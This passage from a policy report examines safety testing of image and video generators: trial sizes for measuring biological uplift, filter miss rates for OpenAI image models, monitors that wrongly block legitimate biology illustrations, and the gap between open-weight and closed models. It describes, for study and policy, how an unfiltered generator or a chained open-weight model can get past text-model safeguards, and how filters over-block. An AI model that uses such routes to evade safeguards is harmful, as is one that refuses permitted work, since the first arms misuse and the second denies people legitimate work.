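people per group, or 270 in all. At an invented cost of $600 each for payment, supervision and grading, the trial would cost about $160,000. The number of people depends heavily on the size of the effect and on how well the trial runs:

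| What the trial has to detect | Pass rate without and with the generator | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of 20 points | 20% and 40% | 80 |
| A gain of 15 points | 20% and 35% | 135 |
| The same gain, but the expert misjudges one attempt in ten | 26% and 38% | 235 |
| A gain of 10 points | 20% and 30% | 290 |
| A gain of 15 points, but half the group never opens the generator | 20% and 27.5% | 500 |
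| A gain of 5 points | 20% and 25% | 1,090 |

The practice hour could therefore save a lot of money, and so could adding a second person to do the grading. But even if the trial found no difference, it might not rule out a meaningful gain. With 135 people per group and a pass rate of 20% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 9.5 percentage points either way, so a gain of 9 points would still be possible. The company would have to decide before the trial how large a gain it could tolerate.

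### With or without safeguards on the text model

The result also depends on whether the text model refuses dangerous requests. Researchers could run the trial both ways, with an unfiltered image generator each time. These results are invented:

| Text model | Pass rate without the generator | Pass rate with the generator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its safeguards | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Without safeguards | 31% | 34% | 3 points |

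The 18-point gain shows that, in this case, an unfiltered image generator would give people a way around the text model's filters, so the generator needs filters of its own. The 3-point gain shows that pictures add little here to what words can teach.

A company that ran only the unsafeguarded version might conclude that pictures are harmless and release the generator unfiltered. If it ran only the safeguarded version, it might conclude that pictures are unusually good at teaching dangerous skills, even though most of the gain came from information the text model had withheld.

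The safeguarded version of the test is harder to run. A text model won't refuse to help with a harmless procedure, so the developer would have to set the model's filters to treat that procedure as forbidden, which outside researchers usually can't do. The result would also be valid only until the company changed its filters, while the unsafeguarded result would be valid until the models themselves changed.

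To measure the generator against Google's or OpenAI's weapons threshold, the trial would need another group that had only web search, because neither company's baseline includes today's chatbots.

### A manipulation threshold for media

A separate manipulation threshold for media could refer to people who see a model's output as well as those who interact with the model. Google's refers only to the second group. The new threshold could apply to a generator whose clips persuade viewers much better than existing ones do, even if the generator has no biology knowledge and can't hold a conversation.

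Money would not be the main obstacle to testing this. To compare average opinions between two groups, researchers need about

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a small advantage of 0.05 for clips from a new generator over clips from an old one takes about 6,300 people per group. At $2 per person for a short online survey, that comes to roughly $25,000.

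The difficulty is interpreting the result. There is no agreed test for severe manipulation by media, because nobody has settled how large an effect would be severe. A persuasion test would also miss a fake that misleads a few officials for an hour without changing anyone's politics. If the threshold were set too low, it could count a good public health film as severe manipulation, since such a film also changes beliefs on purpose.

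Companies could start by publishing two comparisons between each major new video generator and its predecessor: how much their clips change opinions, and how long professional analysts take to expose their fakes. A formal threshold would probably be arbitrary until a few releases had provided numbers to base it on.

### How often the filters miss

Once a company decides that a generator is dangerous, it relies mostly on filters. To test the filters on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus of those judgments determined whether the image counted as breaking the rules.

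| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the filters | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by the filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of images that broke the rules | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In standard mode, the 3.9% miss rate and the 99.1% safety rate come from the same 27 images, which are 3.9% of the 685 forbidden images but only 0.9% of all 3,112. The miss rate describes the filters, while the safety rate also counts images that were harmless to begin with, so it depends on the choice of prompts. If OpenAI had added 10,000 innocent requests to the test, the safety rate would have risen to about 99.8% without any improvement in the filters.

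In thinking mode, the filters missed forbidden images more than three times as often, but the safety rate barely changed because the model turned more of the hostile requests into harmless pictures. The remaining forbidden images may also have been harder to recognise.

OpenAI uses one filter on prompts and another on images. In standard mode, the prompt filter alone would have missed 22.8% of the forbidden images and the image filter 12.7%. If they failed independently, both would miss

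0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 2.9%

or 20 images. They actually missed 27, so some requests tend to fool both, and adding a third filter of the same kind might help less than its own score would suggest.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reported outcomes as shares of all prompts. The larger model, Sunburst, produced a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts. The filters blocked 21.9%, and a forbidden image got through for 1.09%. On the same prompts, Images 2.0 let through 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI no longer gave the catch rate of each filter or the number of forbidden images, so readers can't calculate a miss rate comparable to April's 3.9%. Assuming every blocked prompt would have led to a forbidden image, the miss rate is 4.7% (1.09 divided by 1.09 plus 21.9). The true rate could be higher, because some blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures.

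The new format does show results by category. Sunburst's worst category was violent and non-violent wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts led to a forbidden image, compared with 0.52% for sexual content. Biology had no separate figure.

### The biological policy and the pictures it blocks

OpenAI's biological safeguards for images have two stages. First, a monitoring model checks every prompt, uploaded picture and finished image against an image-specific version of the company's biological safety policy. If it finds a violation, it stops the generation. Later, human reviewers and models with advanced biological knowledge look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

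In April, OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It reported that recall, the share of dangerous images the monitor catches, and precision, the share of flagged images that are dangerous, were "comparable" to those of its text monitors, but it published neither figure. The test was large enough to give a useful figure for recall. If all 772 images were dangerous and the monitor caught 95% of them, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI must also have used harmless images to measure precision, because otherwise every flag would be correct, but it did not say how many. In September it repeated the conclusion without giving the size of the test set.

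Without these figures, it is hard to know how much legitimate science the monitor blocks. A drawing of how a virus enters a cell may be for a school textbook, and a diagram of laboratory equipment may be for a safety course. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. If one in a thousand were a legitimate biology illustration and the monitor wrongly blocked 1% of those (both shares are invented), it would stop 40,000 legitimate pictures a week. If people also made 400 dangerous requests and the monitor caught 380, more than 99% of the blocked pictures would be harmless. A monitor can therefore have high precision on a test set with many dangerous images and still be wrong about most of the images it blocks in ordinary use.

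The rate of over-blocking is unknown. The closest published figure is for Sora 2, whose political persuasion filter blocked 1.3% of harmless test videos. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the image model's filter had rejected as sexual a scene of two women in goth make-up leading an aerobics class. This is one person's experience and doesn't involve biology, but it shows the kind of mistake such filters can make.

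A company can reduce this drawback without switching the monitor off. The generator could draw the general mechanism and leave out quantities and conditions, much as thinking mode already turns some forbidden requests into harmless pictures. Google's list of possible safeguards includes user verification, which could give textbook publishers and university staff more freedom, though students and freelance illustrators would find it harder to qualify.

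Video would need a more complicated monitor. For Sora 2, OpenAI checked prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. A biological policy for video would also have to account for the order of events, because each frame of a demonstration can look harmless by itself.

### How far behind are open-weight generators?

None of these filters apply to open-weight models, so blocking a picture on a hosted service only delays people who want to make it. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

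In late September 2026, the best open-weight image generator was about ten months to a year behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks image generators on its *Text to Image Leaderboard* by asking people which of two pictures they prefer. OpenAI's Images 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195 Elo points. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1035, so people would prefer Sunburst's picture about 72% of the time. Qwen-Image-2.1 had just come out, and it scored about the same as ByteDance's closed Seedream 4.0 from September 2025 and well below Google's Nano Banana Pro from November 2025.

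Video has changed much faster. In June, two closed models led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1211 points each, while the best open-weight model, Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, had 976. That gap means people would have preferred the closed models about four times in five. In July, the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of H3. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a later list on a different scale, puts H3 274 points above the better of the two LTX-2.3 models, which is more than the June gap between open and closed models. By November, an open-weight model was among the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

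The gap could soon disappear for at least one kind of video. In November, the Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which beat ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.5 at animating a still image in Artificial Analysis's comparison (Zhang, *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2*, 2026). Sand.ai plans to release the model's weights as soon as possible (量子位, *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一*, 2026). It had already released the weights of a smaller preview version in August, which ranked sixth on an Artificial Analysis video leaderboard (鹭羽, *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了*, 2026).

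These rankings measure which pictures people like, so a diagram can rank well and still be wrong. For technical content, the gap between open-weight and closed language models may be a better guide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. A user could have an open-weight language model work out what a diagram should contain, then have an image generator with less technical knowledge draw it. The delay for accurate technical pictures might therefore be shorter than the image rankings suggest, though nobody appears to have measured it.

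Companies also build on each other's open-weight models. In October, the video firm Pika released Pika-H3-Flex, which is apparently a further-trained version of MiniMax's model. It runs locally and makes video with sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). If MiniMax had tested H3 before its release, the results would have shown little about what Pika's training added.

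### Which developers a policy would reach

Extending the existing policies would cover the best image generators but not the best video generators. The top 13 models in the September image ranking all came from OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which have frontier safety policies. The highest-ranked model from a specialist firm, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [flex], ranked 22nd. In the June video ranking, the top three models came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou, which were not on METR's 2025 list of companies with such policies. Google's Veo 3.1 was fourth.

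This is less of a problem for weapons than for deception, because the evidence of biological uplift so far concerns image generators that draw on a language model's knowledge. Five companies could do most of what is needed to address the weapons risk by changing how they apply their existing policies. But someone making deceptive video can choose among several strong generators whose developers have made no such commitments.

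A small specialist firm may not be able to afford biosecurity staff. It could still explain in writing why it hasn't tested a model, and an industry body or government institute could supply a standard screening test. Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's help. Anyone with the right hardware can download Qwen-Image-2.1 and give it exam questions to answer in pictures. They can also train it further on harmless laboratory images to see how much it improves. A bad result would come too late to withdraw that model, but it could persuade the developer to hold back the next one.
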